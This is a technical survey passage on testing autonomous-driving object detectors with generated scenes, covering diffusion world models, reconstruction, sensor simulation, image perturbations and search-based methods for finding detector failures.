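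Small objects are especially at risk. A pedestrian 40 metres ahead of SMIRK's camera fills 14 by 40 pixels, about 0.16% of the image. With Stable Diffusion's compression, that is five grid cells high and less than two wide. Because the pedestrian takes up so little of the image, a network that draws the street well and the pedestrian badly would still have a low average loss.

### From boxes to driving video

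Most scene descriptions for driving contain 3D boxes rather than label maps, so the generator has to convert them. Tao and colleagues project each corner v of a box into the camera image with

(x₁, x₂, x₃) = K(Rv + t),

where R and t describe the camera's orientation and position, and K contains the focal length and image centre. The corner appears at pixel (x₁/x₃, x₂/x₃). The system fills the outline around the eight corners with the object's class and passes this mask to the diffusion model. It also adds information from a top-down road map, which worked better with a small weight than with a large one.

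A flat mask loses some of the geometry, as *ConsisDrive* (2026) notes. A car driving towards the camera can have the same outline as one driving away. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) addresses this by drawing road users as 3D blocks whose shading shows direction and depth. OmniDreams is a driving world model, a network that generates the next stretch of sensor data as the scene and the vehicle's actions change. Its inputs are the drawing of blocks and lane lines, a text prompt for weather and light, a first camera frame, and its memory of earlier frames. NVIDIA trained it on about 21,000 hours of driving. The single-camera version has 2 billion parameters and produces 68 frames per second at 704 by 1280 pixels on one high-end graphics processor.

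NVIDIA also ran an existing vehicle detector, BEVFormer, on the generated video. BEVFormer scored 0.221 out of 1 with an intermediate version of OmniDreams and 0.400 with the final one, on a form of average precision that tolerates distance errors. The detector and its task were the same both times, so the whole difference came from the generator. NVIDIA gives no score for the corresponding real video, so it is hard to know how many of the remaining errors come from BEVFormer itself. *WorldLens* (2025) runs perception models on both real and generated data to measure how much performance is lost on generated data.

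Quality also falls as a video gets longer, because the model builds each new segment on its own earlier output. In 20-second OmniDreams videos, the statistical distance from real videos rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five, even after training aimed at this problem. Early frames are therefore a better choice for testers who only need single scenes.

*HelloWorld* (2026) describes another 2-billion-parameter model, which generates seven synchronised camera views. It handles the vehicle's own motion separately from the boxes and the map. Motion and scene contents are harder to vary independently when a model receives only a drawing from the camera's viewpoint, because changing the camera's path changes the whole drawing.

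### What happens without the boxes

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (November 2026) compares generation with and without boxes. Its model adds a ControlNet to Stable Video Diffusion, a video version of the model that Zhang and colleagues used. This new model takes a first frame, the path of the camera vehicle and, optionally, a box for each surrounding road user in every frame. The border colour of each box shows the road user's class, and the fill colour identifies the individual road user across frames.

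In example clips generated without boxes, some road users were missing or in the wrong place. With the full sequence of boxes, they appeared where they should. The training loss also gives small objects more influence. It multiplies the squared error in each grid cell by

W = 1 + qA,

where A is larger in cells covered by a box, and q is 1 if boxes are available and 0 otherwise. Generated road users followed their boxes more closely with this weighting than without it, and the improvement was greater for pedestrians than for vehicles.

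Control was still imperfect. When the researchers moved boxes sideways from their recorded positions, the generated road users tended to move less than their boxes. A line fitted to road-user movement against box movement had a slope of 0.96 for vehicles and 0.84 for pedestrians. If the line passes through zero, a pedestrian whose box moves 3.2 metres moves only about 2.7 metres in the video. The difference is just over SMIRK's 50-centimetre limit, so a detector that located the generated pedestrian perfectly would fail the test. The researchers measured the road users' positions with another detector, so some of the shortfall may be measurement error.

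Models that determine how other road users move may also remove the danger from a scene. The researchers gave three models a frame from half a second before each of 100 real collisions, without any boxes. Two earlier models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in 9 and 12 cases, respectively. The new model, whose training data included accident videos, did so in 86. In some of the videos without a collision, the road user on a collision course vanished. A tester who used the labels from the original recording would then wrongly count the absent road user as a missed detection.

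Training the new model took 1,496 GPU hours. It generates 25 frames at 512 by 320 pixels in about 23 seconds, which is far slower than OmniDreams, though the two models ran on different hardware.

### Images from written requirements

Some tests don't need an exact bounding box. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) starts from written requirements, such as that a network must not accelerate while another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in its lane. It uses the condition as the prompt for an image generator, then checks the network's output against the required behaviour. The paper tests a network that steers and accelerates, but the same method would work for a detector that must report a vehicle whenever the condition holds.

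When Mozumder and colleagues only prompted Flux, an existing model, its images looked plausible, but the camera's height and angle varied and some cars faced the wrong way. They therefore labelled 10,885 CARLA images automatically, selected those that met each condition and used them to train a small set of additional weights for Flux. Training took an average of 82.5 minutes per driving requirement. Because the training images came from CARLA, the generated images resemble a simulator's output rather than a real camera's.

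On average, 82.3% of the generated driving images met their condition, according to separate classifiers. Distances caused the most trouble. One requirement was for the network to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead. About 11.3% of the tests failed, but all 30 failures that the researchers inspected had a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate. The researchers suspected that the generator could not learn the exact distance, so they removed training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead. Then only one test in 1,000 failed, and that image also broke the condition.

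Written requirements are therefore convenient for testing whether an object is present, but poor for testing its position. The prompt does not specify where the box should be, so the tester has no r(s) precise enough to reveal a 50-centimetre error.

### Rebuilding a recorded drive

Reconstruction starts from a real recording, so most of the scene already looks like the camera's own images. A common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs. Each has a position, shape, colour and opacity. To render a pixel, the system sorts the blobs along the line of sight and blends them from front to back:

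C = Σᵢ cᵢαᵢ Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎(1 − αⱼ),

where cᵢ is the colour of blob i and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. The product is the share of light that passes through all the blobs in front. An optimiser adjusts the blobs until the rendered images match the recorded ones.

To edit a scene, the system must also separate the vehicles from the background. Theocharous and colleagues used Street Gaussians, which rebuilds the static surroundings as one cloud and each vehicle as a separate rigid object. They can then move a car by shifting and turning all its blobs together, and the new position gives its label. Their system, CriticalScenes, picks a point on the recorded route and sends another vehicle towards it on a collision course. The images are meant for training driving software to avoid collisions, but they could also be used to test a detector.

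The main obstacle is that recordings often don't show every side of a car. If a recording shows only the back, the system has little information about the front. CriticalScenes therefore stores which of eight viewing directions the camera covered for each car and gives priority to cars that the new scene will show from similar angles. After rendering, a diffusion model repairs missing or distorted areas.

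Theocharous and colleagues applied the system to 53 recorded scenes:

| Step | Interactions |
|---|---|
| Attempted | 1,060 |
| Had a feasible path for the other vehicle | 979 |
| Selected for rendering, with an eye to variety | 259 |
| Accepted after automatic checks and visual inspection | 188 |

Rebuilding a scene took a median of 59.2 minutes. Each further version took about 2.8 minutes, mostly for the repair step. The total time averaged about 19.5 minutes per accepted scene, and this average would fall if testers made more versions of each reconstruction.

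The detectors in two driving systems found 99.5% and 98.0% of the inserted vehicles at 5 to 15 metres, but only 71.8% and 65.0% at 25 to 35 metres. These figures exclude hidden vehicles and probably overstate the detectors' performance, because one of the acceptance checks was whether a detector could find the vehicle. That check makes sense for training data, but in a detector test it would discard some of the failures the tester is looking for.

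CriticalScenes also moves only vehicles. A rigid cloud of blobs cannot reproduce a walking pedestrian, whose shape changes with every step, and NVIDIA describes such motion as notoriously difficult to reconstruct. For now, the method is poorly suited to the pedestrian in the braking example.

The camera also cannot move far from the recorded route. *GA-Drive* (2026) tested a lane change in which the camera moved 10 centimetres sideways per frame for 40 frames, ending 4 metres from its original path. Four reconstruction methods produced obvious artefacts during the move.

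### Lidar and radar

A lidar sends out laser pulses and measures how long each reflection takes to return. A generator can store the result as a range image, in which each pixel represents a direction and contains a distance. A slightly blurred edge is harmless in a photograph, but in a range image it can create false points. If a pedestrian stands 25 metres away in front of a wall at 45 metres, averaging the two distances creates a point at 35 metres, where there is nothing. Researchers call this depth bleeding, and it can change the shape a detector receives.

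Some lidar pulses never return, for instance because they go into the sky or hit a surface that reflects too little light. HelloWorld predicts separately whether a return exists and how far away it is, because a missing return is not the same as a distance of zero. It also generates the strength of each return. The model creates the lidar data from its seven generated camera images, which helps keep the camera and lidar data consistent. But a pedestrian missing from the images may then be missing from the lidar data too, and a test of the combined sensors could not reveal the mistake.

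Radar needs still more from the scene description. It measures speed along the line of sight through the Doppler effect, in which motion changes the frequency of the reflected wave by

Δf = 2vf₀ / c,

where v is the speed towards the radar, f₀ is the transmitted frequency and c is the speed of light. For a 77 GHz radar standing still, a pedestrian approaching at 1.4 metres per second produces a shift of about 720 Hz. A snapshot of positions cannot supply this number, so s must include velocities. Reflections also depend strongly on material and shape, and a signal that bounces off a wall or barrier may create a ghost object. A radar generator has to model these paths even where they make no difference to the camera image.

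### Choosing a generator

| | Graphics engine | Layout-conditioned network | Reconstruction with edited vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label control | Exact | Approximate, with objects sometimes missing or shifted | Exact positions, but artefacts may hide or distort an object |
| Realism | Limited by the models and materials | High for familiar scenes, less reliable for unusual layouts | High near the recorded views |
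| Main cost | Building 3D models | Collecting data and training the network | Recording the drive, plus about an hour per scene in CriticalScenes |
| Freedom of viewpoint | Any position | Wide, but limited by the training data | Close to the recorded route |

A graphics engine is the safest first choice for the pedestrian 40 metres ahead, because an error of even a few pixels matters. If the detector fails on the rendered image, the tester can generate a more realistic version of the same scene to check whether the failure depends on the engine's style. ConsisDrive combines the two approaches by using 3D boxes and road maps from a graphics system to control a video generator.

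Generative networks can also repair reconstructions. NVIDIA trained a version of OmniDreams that starts from a damaged rendering instead of pure noise and removes blur, ghosting and gaps. This makes more camera positions usable, but the network redraws the pixels after the labels have been set from the geometry, so a tester has to check that the repair has not removed or reshaped the object under test.

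## Which disturbances of the image leave the right answer unchanged?

Blur, sensor noise, overexposure, a smear on the lens and heavy compression change the image but not the scene description, so the right answer r(s) still holds as long as the pedestrian remains visible. If a disturbance shifts or stretches the image, the right answer has to be shifted or stretched to match.

### Invariance and equivariance

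Let x = g(s) be the clean image and T_c a perturbation of strength c, such as a blur c pixels wide. An output is invariant if it stays the same under the perturbation. The requirement is

D(f(T_c(x)), r(s)) ≤ ε for every c ≤ c_max,

where D is the difference between two outputs, ε is the tolerance and c_max is the strongest disturbance that the detector must withstand. Suppose the centre of the pedestrian's true box lies at pixel column 400. SMIRK's limit of 50 centimetres corresponds to about 11 pixels at 40 metres, so ε is 11. If the detector puts the box at column 404 in a blurred copy, it passes. If it puts the box at column 415 or returns no box, it fails.

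An output is equivariant if it moves with the image in a known way. The requirement becomes

D(f(T_c(x)), M_c(r(s))) ≤ ε,

where M_c moves the boxes as T_c moves the pixels. If the tester shifts the whole image 20 pixels to the right, the correct centre moves to column 420. A detected box at column 418 passes, and one that stays at column 404 fails. If the tester instead enlarges the image by 25% from its top left corner, the centre moves to column 500 and the box grows from 14 by 40 to 17.5 by 50 pixels. For a detector that reports distances in metres, enlarging the image also changes the distance. With the same camera, a box 25% taller belongs to a pedestrian 32 metres away, not 40.

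In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues apply these rules to each part of the output separately. When objects move in the image, the box positions must move with them, while the box sizes, the classes and the set of detected objects stay the same. Added noise must leave all four unchanged.

When a disturbance moves the objects in an image, the labelled boxes need to move too, which testers can easily forget. Some collections of perturbations include an elastic distortion that bends the image, but leave the boxes where they were. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) warn that part of the resulting drop in a detector's score comes from the misplaced labels.

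A tester with only unlabelled recordings can replace r(s) with the detector's output on the clean image, but this measures consistency rather than correctness. When Hu and colleagues added a little noise to a street photograph, the detector YOLOv4 labelled a sign as a traffic light, but it also found a car it had missed in the clean image. Comparing the two outputs counts both changes as failures, although the second is an improvement. With a generated scene, the tester has r(s) and can tell the error from the improvement.

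Detectors can violate equivariance even for tiny shifts. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, placed each test photograph on a black background in four positions, at most one pixel apart in each direction. They looked for the combinations of positions that gave the highest and lowest average precision over the whole test set. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the gap between these deliberately chosen extremes was 5.1 to 8.1 points for three detectors of the time, and the score for unshifted images lay roughly in the middle. One cause of the gap is that these networks shrink the image in stages and keep only some of the values, so a one-pixel shift changes which values remain. Smoothing before each of these steps narrowed the gap by about 30% in the two detectors they tried it on.

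There is good reason to set the tolerance ε in metres rather than as a permitted drop in mAP. Borji (2022), in *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations*, found that moving a detector's boxes by a single pixel lowered its mAP by 8.4%, and by 23.1% for small objects. A tester who sets ε in mAP may therefore reject a detector for errors of about 4 centimetres at 40 metres.

### Fog, blur and dirt as formulas

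*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives formulas for four common disturbances. For fog, the new brightness of a pixel is

I′ = (1 − α)I + 255αM,

where I is the old brightness from 0 to 255, α is the opacity, between 0.4 and 0.8, and M is a cloudy pattern of values between 0 and 1. Suppose a coat of brightness 40 stands out against a wall of brightness 120. With α = 0.6 and M = 0.8, the coat rises to 138 and the wall to 170. The difference between them falls from 80 to 32.

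This formula applies fog equally to near and far objects, but real fog hides distant objects more. A tester who has the scene description knows all the distances, so it is usually better to add the fog to s and let the generator render it.

Motion blur replaces each pixel with the average of k neighbours in the same row, where k is between 15 and 34. This may barely affect a nearby car 300 pixels wide, but if k is 34, a pedestrian 14 pixels wide contributes at most 41% of any pixel's colour. The formula for dirt on the lens replaces two to four random ellipses with a heavily blurred version of the image. If an ellipse covers the pedestrian completely, r(s) is no longer a fair answer. The tester can check for this because s gives the pedestrian's position.

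The same visible effect can have several causes. Becker and colleagues classify disturbances by their effect and by whether they arise in the environment, in the sensor and optics, in image processing or during transmission. Blur, for example, may come from a badly focused lens, movement during the exposure or software that smooths the image. Motion blur usually runs in one direction, while blur from poor focus varies with distance. A detector that withstands one kind of artificial blur may therefore fail on another.

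Most early collections of disturbed images used photographs from the web. *DRIVE-C* (2026) instead applies 12 kinds of disturbance, each at five strengths, to real driving footage, which preserves the viewpoint of a car's camera. Generative networks can also add snow or rain to a photograph, but this comes close to changing the scene. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* that such edits often alter other parts of the image and may remove an object, so the old labels need checking.

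### How strong may a disturbance be?

No camera can see through thick enough fog, so a failure counts against the detector only if the disturbance's strength stays below a limit, c_max. Many collections of disturbances grade strength from 1 to 5, but these grades are not comparable between types of disturbance. Becker and colleagues measured the disturbances with PSNR, a logarithmic measure of the average squared change in the pixels, in which lower values mean larger changes. Fog at level 1 scored 13.9 decibels and pixelation at level 5 scored 23.5, so the mildest fog changed the pixels more than the harshest pixelation. By LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, the pixelation was the larger change, at 0.34 compared with 0.21 for the fog.

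Pixel distance is a particularly poor guide when the important object is small. The pedestrian covers 560 of the 360,960 pixels in SMIRK's image. If a tester paints over the pedestrian, changing each of those pixels by 100 brightness levels, the mean squared change over the whole image is 560 × 100² / 360,960 = 15.5. Brightening every pixel by 20 levels gives a mean squared change of 400, about 26 times as large, even though the pedestrian is still there.

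A large research field nevertheless relies on pixel distance. Yan and Yin (2025) explain in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* that an attacker looks for a change too small for a person to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Such changes matter for security, but they are weak evidence about natural driving because the attacker calculates them by adjusting many pixels together to exploit the network's weaknesses. Rain and sensor noise arise independently of the network, so they are very unlikely to form the same pattern. Otte, Yang and Oswan (2024) therefore consider common disturbances the more practical concern in *Data-driven Verification of DNNs for Object Recognition*.

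A more useful limit is what a person can still see, though formulas that estimate visibility can set this limit too high. In their requirements paper, Hu and colleagues used such a formula to conclude that noise in the street photograph was invisible up to a variance of 0.067. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as in much image software, the standard deviation at that limit is about 26% of the full range, which anyone would notice. YOLOv4's output had already changed at a variance of 0.001.

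Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, asked people instead. They showed images to about 2,000 participants for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car in them. The images had undergone one of eight transformations, such as frost, blur or a change of contrast. The researchers measured the visible change as

Δ = 1 − VIF,

where VIF estimates how much of the visual information survives. They set Δ to zero if the change was invisible or improved the image. For each transformation, they then estimated the value of Δ at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. It was 0.98 for defocus blur but only 0.48 for random colour changes, so even a measure designed around human vision needs a separate limit for each disturbance.

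Within these limits, a network's accuracy must be at least as high as on the original images. None of 13 image classifiers met this requirement with 95% confidence, although some came close. With added noise, ResNet50 was right 99.1% of the time, short of the required 99.5%. The limits apply only to the kind of image the participants saw. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on ordinary photographs and 0.61 on a collection of tiny ones. Testers would therefore need a new experiment to set limits for a pedestrian 14 pixels wide.

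Judging disturbed images by eye takes less work. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) strengthened each disturbance until they could no longer understand the scene. They set the maximum at the last level they could still understand and divided the range into five equal steps. But a street can remain understandable after a black rectangle has covered a pedestrian, so a detector test should require the person judging the image to find the pedestrian.

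Human sight can't set the limit for disturbances to lidar data, so testers need to set it in physical quantities. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) simulates rain in lidar data at three rainfall rates and in camera images at three drop densities, and labels each set easy, mid and hard. An engineer can compare the rainfall rates, but not the drop densities, with the weather in the operational design domain.

### From disturbed images to driving

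For the 2025 benchmark, Lambertenghi and colleagues found 2,943 papers on image perturbations. They began with the most cited and most recent, and stopped when ten studies in a row added nothing new. This gave them 38 categories of perturbation, including noise, blur, weather, colour changes, drawn patterns and images restyled by generative networks. They dropped five that could produce invalid driving images, such as rotation and reflection. They also dropped zoom blur, which took 95.6 milliseconds per image and would have slowed the simulators, leaving 32 categories.

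They tested two systems. SegFormer labels every pixel of an image, and they ran it on rendered street scenes. DAVE-2 turns camera images directly into steering and speed commands. It drove on ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, with every disturbance at five strengths. Without disturbances, SegFormer had a mean IoU of 0.66 and DAVE-2 completed every road. The table shows averages over the five strengths for some of the disturbances.

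| Disturbance | SegFormer's IoU | DAVE-2 roads completed, Udacity | DAVE-2 roads completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Sample pairing (blending two regions of the image) | 0.41 | 54% | 90% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Impulse noise badly damaged SegFormer's labels but hardly affected DAVE-2's driving, while snow did the reverse in the Udacity simulator. Some of this difference must come from the systems, which are different networks with different tasks. But DAVE-2's results also differed between the two simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues think this is probably because Udacity models wheel friction and Donkey Car does not.

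Shifting the image caused the most failures in Udacity, where DAVE-2 completed only 20% of the roads. This result is hard to interpret because a shifted image looks as if the car were somewhere else on the road, so the right steering command for that image has probably changed, although the test assumes it hasn't. A network that steers correctly for the shifted image may well steer the real car off the road.

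Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the experiment with a Volkswagen Passat on a public street with parked cars. They applied 72 camera and lidar disturbances to recordings, then replayed recordings on the car's computers to see which disturbances ran fast enough. They inserted those into the live sensor data while the car drove at 20 km/h. The camera images went to a steering network similar to DAVE-2, and the lidar data to software that groups nearby points into boxes and plans a path around the boxes.

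The study weakens the case for relying on recordings alone. For the camera, the rank correlation between the error on recordings and the failure rate on the road was 0.56, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. None of the five worst cases on recordings was among the five worst on the road. JPEG compression caused less than half as much error on recordings as raindrops did, but the car oversteered at the three highest levels of compression and completed the route with the heaviest raindrops.

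The correlation for lidar was weaker, at 0.40. When the researchers added impulse noise to recordings, the software still found 96% of its original boxes, but on the road the car failed at all three noise strengths. When they randomly removed points instead, the software kept only 74% of its boxes, yet the car completed the route at the highest strength. The researchers made 119 test drives for dozens of disturbances, so chance may explain part of why the disturbances ranked differently on the road than on recordings. Neither system used a trained object detector, so this evidence is indirect for detector tests.

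Disturbances could be used only if they took no more than 0.2 seconds to simulate per lidar scan. Two detailed models of snow took about 22 and 36 seconds. A simple rule replaced such models, keeping a point at distance d with probability e^(−αd). With α = 0.02 per metre, the rule keeps 82% of the points at 10 metres but only 45% of those at 40 metres. It also adds false points close to the sensor that resemble reflections from snowflakes.

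Simple artificial disturbances can resemble real ones closely enough to be useful in training. Researchers retrained a steering network on artificially disturbed images, then tested it and the original with mud on the windscreen, raindrops, glare or a wet road. The retrained network completed all 12 runs and the original only one, although both had trained on the same street.

### Why a chain of harmless disturbances can break a network

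Rain, poor light and a dirty windscreen often occur together, so a tester also needs to combine disturbances. Otte and colleagues at Siemens searched for combinations that degrade the output of a network that marks railway tracks in images from the front of a train. Each combination is a chain of six different disturbances, chosen from 12 and applied in a particular order. There are 665,280 such chains, not counting the possible settings for each disturbance. Rain alone has six settings, including the size, speed and angle of the drops.

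The search maximises the average loss of accuracy,

e(θ) = (1/N) Σ [IoU on the clean image − IoU on the disturbed image],

where θ contains the order and all the settings, and N is the number of images. Many search methods use gradients, which show how the error responds to a tiny change in each setting. Rain and similar effects generally provide no gradient, so Otte and colleagues used differential evolution. This method mixes the settings of existing chains to create new ones and keeps those that cause larger errors. It needs only the network's output. With 5,000 attempts, a group of 300 images took about 20 hours.

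Each disturbance setting was limited to a value that reduced the IoU by about 1% on average across all images, to exclude trivial failures. The images were then sorted into 30 groups of similar scenes, and a search found the worst chain of disturbances for each group. These chains reduced the IoU by 0.08 in several groups of open landscapes and by 0.65 at night and in tunnels. Blur appeared in every chain, usually near the beginning.

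Part of the explanation is that the 1% limit is an average over all images. A loss of contrast that hardly matters by day can be serious at night, and the search looks for the worst chain in each group separately. Small losses also add up. Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian a confidence of 0.8 and reports only objects above 0.5. If three disturbances each lower the confidence by 0.12, the detector still reports the pedestrian after any two of them, but not after all three.

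Disturbances can also amplify each other. In the fog example, the fog reduced the difference between the coat and the wall from 80 to 32 brightness levels. Without fog, the difference is four times the standard deviation of noise at 20 levels. If the tester adds that noise after the fog, the difference is only 1.6 times as large as the noise. If the tester adds it before the fog, the fog formula reduces the noise and the difference by the same factor, so the ratio stays at four.

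Simulated disturbances should be applied in the order in which they would affect a real image, starting with weather, then the lens, the sensor, image processing and transmission. Otte and colleagues did not impose such an order. For snowy scenes with a wiper in view, their search returned the sequence blur, noise, geometric distortion, zoom, rain and padding, although real rain falls in front of the camera and cannot come after sensor noise. Such a sequence reveals a weakness in the network, but an engineer should confirm the failure with the disturbances in a physical order before treating it as likely.

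The 1% limit has two further weaknesses. It depends on the network under test, so a network that performs poorly in rain reaches the limit in light rain and is never tested in heavy rain. It also restricts each setting separately, although six disturbances that are tolerable on their own may together hide the track from a person as well. Otte and colleagues had to switch off the brightness disturbance for several groups of images, including the night images, because it produced trivial failures. A tester can avoid such failures by applying the limit to the finished image and rejecting any chain of disturbances after which a person can no longer see the track.

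## How are changes to the scene found that make the detector fail?

A scene-level perturbation, such as moving or repainting a car, changes the scene description itself, so the tester has to calculate the right answer again each time. Let d be the change. The tester wants a small d for which

D(f(g(s + d)), r(s + d)) > ε,

where D is again the difference between two outputs and ε is the tolerance.

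Suppose the true centre of the pedestrian's box is at pixel column 400 and the detector puts it at column 404, which is an acceptable error. The tester then moves the pedestrian one metre to the right, which is about 23 pixels in SMIRK's image at 40 metres, so the correct column is now 423. If the detector still puts the box at column 404, it is off by 19 pixels, or more than 80 centimetres. If the tester repaints the pedestrian's coat instead, the correct column is still 400.

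A small change to d is harder to define than a small change to pixels, because the parameters in d have different units. One solution is to give each parameter its own limit, such as one metre for the pedestrian's position and ten degrees for the height of the sun. Somebody has to choose these limits, and the choice determines which failures the test can find.

Search methods differ in how much access they need to the detector. Some need only its final output, and others use a score, such as its confidence, to choose the next scene. Gradient methods also need the network's weights, so a tester cannot use them on a detector that a supplier delivers as a sealed component. The experiments described below, from 2017 to 2024, show how the methods work, but the detection scores they report don't show how well current detectors would do.

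### Spreading samples evenly

The simplest approach ignores earlier results and spreads the test scenes evenly over a few meaningful parameters. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, pasted cars onto pictures of roads. In their worked example, three numbers between 0 and 1 describe each image: the car's position across the road, its position along the road, and the contrast. The generator draws the car smaller the closer it is to the vanishing point, where the edges of the road appear to meet, so its size stays plausible. The generator can also vary brightness, which, like contrast, changes the image rather than the scene.

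Random samples tend to form clusters and leave gaps. Dreossi and colleagues used a Halton sequence, which fills the gaps in turn. On the first axis it visits 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and 5/8, and on the second 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9 and 7/9. To check how even a set of m points is, a tester can take any box J inside the parameter space and calculate

|n(J)/m − vol(J)|,

where n(J) is the number of points in the box and vol(J) is the box's share of the total volume. A box that takes up 10% of the space should contain 100 of 1,000 points. If it contains only 70, the value is 0.03. A Halton sequence keeps the largest such value over all boxes low.

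The researchers generated 1,000 images of a Honda Civic on one country road and ran two detectors on them. SqueezeDet was generally accurate but had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road on the right. YOLO had a blind spot on the far left, and its confidence fell with distance. The results might differ with another car or road.

Sampling the space evenly stops working as the number of parameters grows. If a blind spot covers a fifth of each parameter's range, it takes up 0.8% of the space when there are three parameters, and about eight of 1,000 samples fall inside it. With six parameters, it takes up 0.0064%, and 1,000 samples will probably miss it.

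### Changing a photograph together with its labels

Unguided changes can also start from real recordings. Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, changed photographs and their labels together, which they call semantic mutation. A mutation consists of two matching functions, one that turns a photograph x into x′ and one that turns its label map y into y′. The network f passes if f(x′) is close to y′. Nobody has to label the new image by hand, which can take more than 90 minutes for one street photograph.

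To add a car, their program cuts one out of another photograph and pastes it at the same pixel position, without adding a shadow. The car's size and viewing angle are right only if the two photographs have a similar perspective, so the program checks that their vanishing points lie in the same quarter of the image. It also checks that the lower left corner of the car is on the road and that the brightness matches to within about 2%.

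Woodlief and colleagues made 150,000 images from the Cityscapes collection. A third had an added car, a third an added person and a third a repainted car. They ran five segmentation networks on every image and counted an inconsistency whenever the share of correctly labelled pixels fell by at least one percentage point. They found 1,210 inconsistencies in 750,000 runs, about one in 620. Added cars caused 877 of them, added people 280 and repainted cars 53. In one of the worst cases, an added car hid part of a truck, and the network labelled some of the truck as a building.

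The figure for people is hard to interpret. One percentage point of a Cityscapes image is about 21,000 pixels, but an added person could be only 50 pixels tall. A network could miss such a person completely without the test counting an inconsistency, so a test of pedestrian detection should compare objects rather than pixels. The researchers also judged that about half of the larger drops for the network with the most inconsistencies came from unrealistic images.

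The program took only 0.1 to 0.6 seconds per image, but more than 99% of the images revealed no detector failures.

### Letting scores guide the search

A tester can save runs by using earlier results to choose the next scene. Dreossi and colleagues describe one way of doing this, Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts the detector's score for every untested scene u, with a mean μ(u) and an uncertainty σ(u). The next test is the scene with the lowest value of

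μ(u) − √β × σ(u),

where β sets how much the uncertainty counts. Let √β be 2. A scene with a predicted confidence of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.05 gets 0.5. Another with a predicted confidence of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.2 gets 0.3. The tester tries the second scene, because the model knows so little about it that the true confidence could be very low.

Evolutionary search, which Otte and colleagues used to combine disturbances, can also combine and alter scenes. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) uses it in a system called DESIGNATE, which searches over the position and orientation of the camera car in the open-source simulator AirSim. For each view, AirSim produces a label map, and a generative adversarial network trained on photographs of European cities turns the map into a realistic image. The network under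 test, DeepLabV3, labels pixels instead of drawing boxes, so the results are only indirect evidence about detectors.

DESIGNATE minimises two numbers for each image. The first is the IoU between the car pixels that the network finds and the true ones. The second is the image's similarity to earlier results,

1 / (1 + a),

where a is the distance to the nearest image in an archive. Attaoui and colleagues calculated this distance from features that another network extracts. Comparing pixels would be misleading, because turning the camera slightly shifts every pixel but hardly changes the situation.

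The search favours scenes that no other scene beats on both IoU and similarity, where lower is better for each. Suppose scene A has an IoU of 0.2 and a similarity of 0.09, B has 0.5 and 0.05, and C has 0.6 and 0.08. The search favours A for its low IoU and B for its low similarity, but ranks C lower because B beats it on both. DESIGNATE also penalises views from off the road, views without cars, and views in which cars fill 40% or more of the image.

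The researchers made ten runs of 1,200 images each. The median IoU for cars was 0.77 in DESIGNATE's images, compared with 0.85 in random scenes. The difference was much larger among the worst images. The network identified no car pixels correctly in a quarter of DESIGNATE's images, while three quarters of the random images had an IoU of 0.58 or more.

One of DESIGNATE's filters rejects a realistic image if the network being tested does much worse on it than on AirSim's original. The assumption is that the generative network drew the scene wrongly. The filter probably removes many bad images, but it also removes any genuine failure that appears only in the realistic version.

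A score-guided search may also converge on failures of little interest. DeepJanus, an older method, looks for pairs of very similar scenes where the network handles only one correctly. The median IoU on its images was 0.74, slightly lower than on DESIGNATE's. But Attaoui and colleagues inspected the images and found that most of the failures involved cars so far away that they filled only a few pixels.

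### Following the gradient through a renderer

A tester who has the detector's weights can calculate which way to change the scene instead of trying many changes. The calculation also requires a differentiable renderer, which makes it possible to compute how each pixel changes when a scene parameter changes slightly.

In *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples with Differentiable Rendering*, Jain, Wu and colleagues (2019) combined a differentiable renderer with a de-renderer, which recovers scene parameters from an image. From simulated street images, the de-renderer recovered each car's position, orientation, colour and 3D shape, along with the weather and the foliage. They then changed these parameters and rendered the image again.

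Let L be the detector's loss, which rises as its output gets worse, θ the scene parameters and x the image. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂θ = (∂x/∂θ)ᵀ × ∂L/∂x.

Here ∂L/∂x describes how the loss responds to each pixel, and ∂x/∂θ how each pixel responds to each scene parameter. Every step then changes the parameters to

θ + b × sign(∂L/∂θ),

with a separate step size b for each kind of parameter. If moving a car to the right raises the loss and turning it clockwise lowers it, the step moves the car to the right and turns it anticlockwise. Jain and colleagues took six steps, because more made the images unintelligible. They chose the step sizes after three people had inspected the results.

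Changing one kind of parameter at a time had almost no effect on SqueezeDet. In a trial with 50 images per setting, its mAP stayed between 98.2 and 99.7, compared with 99.4 for unchanged images. Changing position and orientation together lowered it to 82, and changing the cars' shapes as well lowered it to 65.9. In the main test, with all three changes and 882 images, mAP fell from 85.95 to 57.78.

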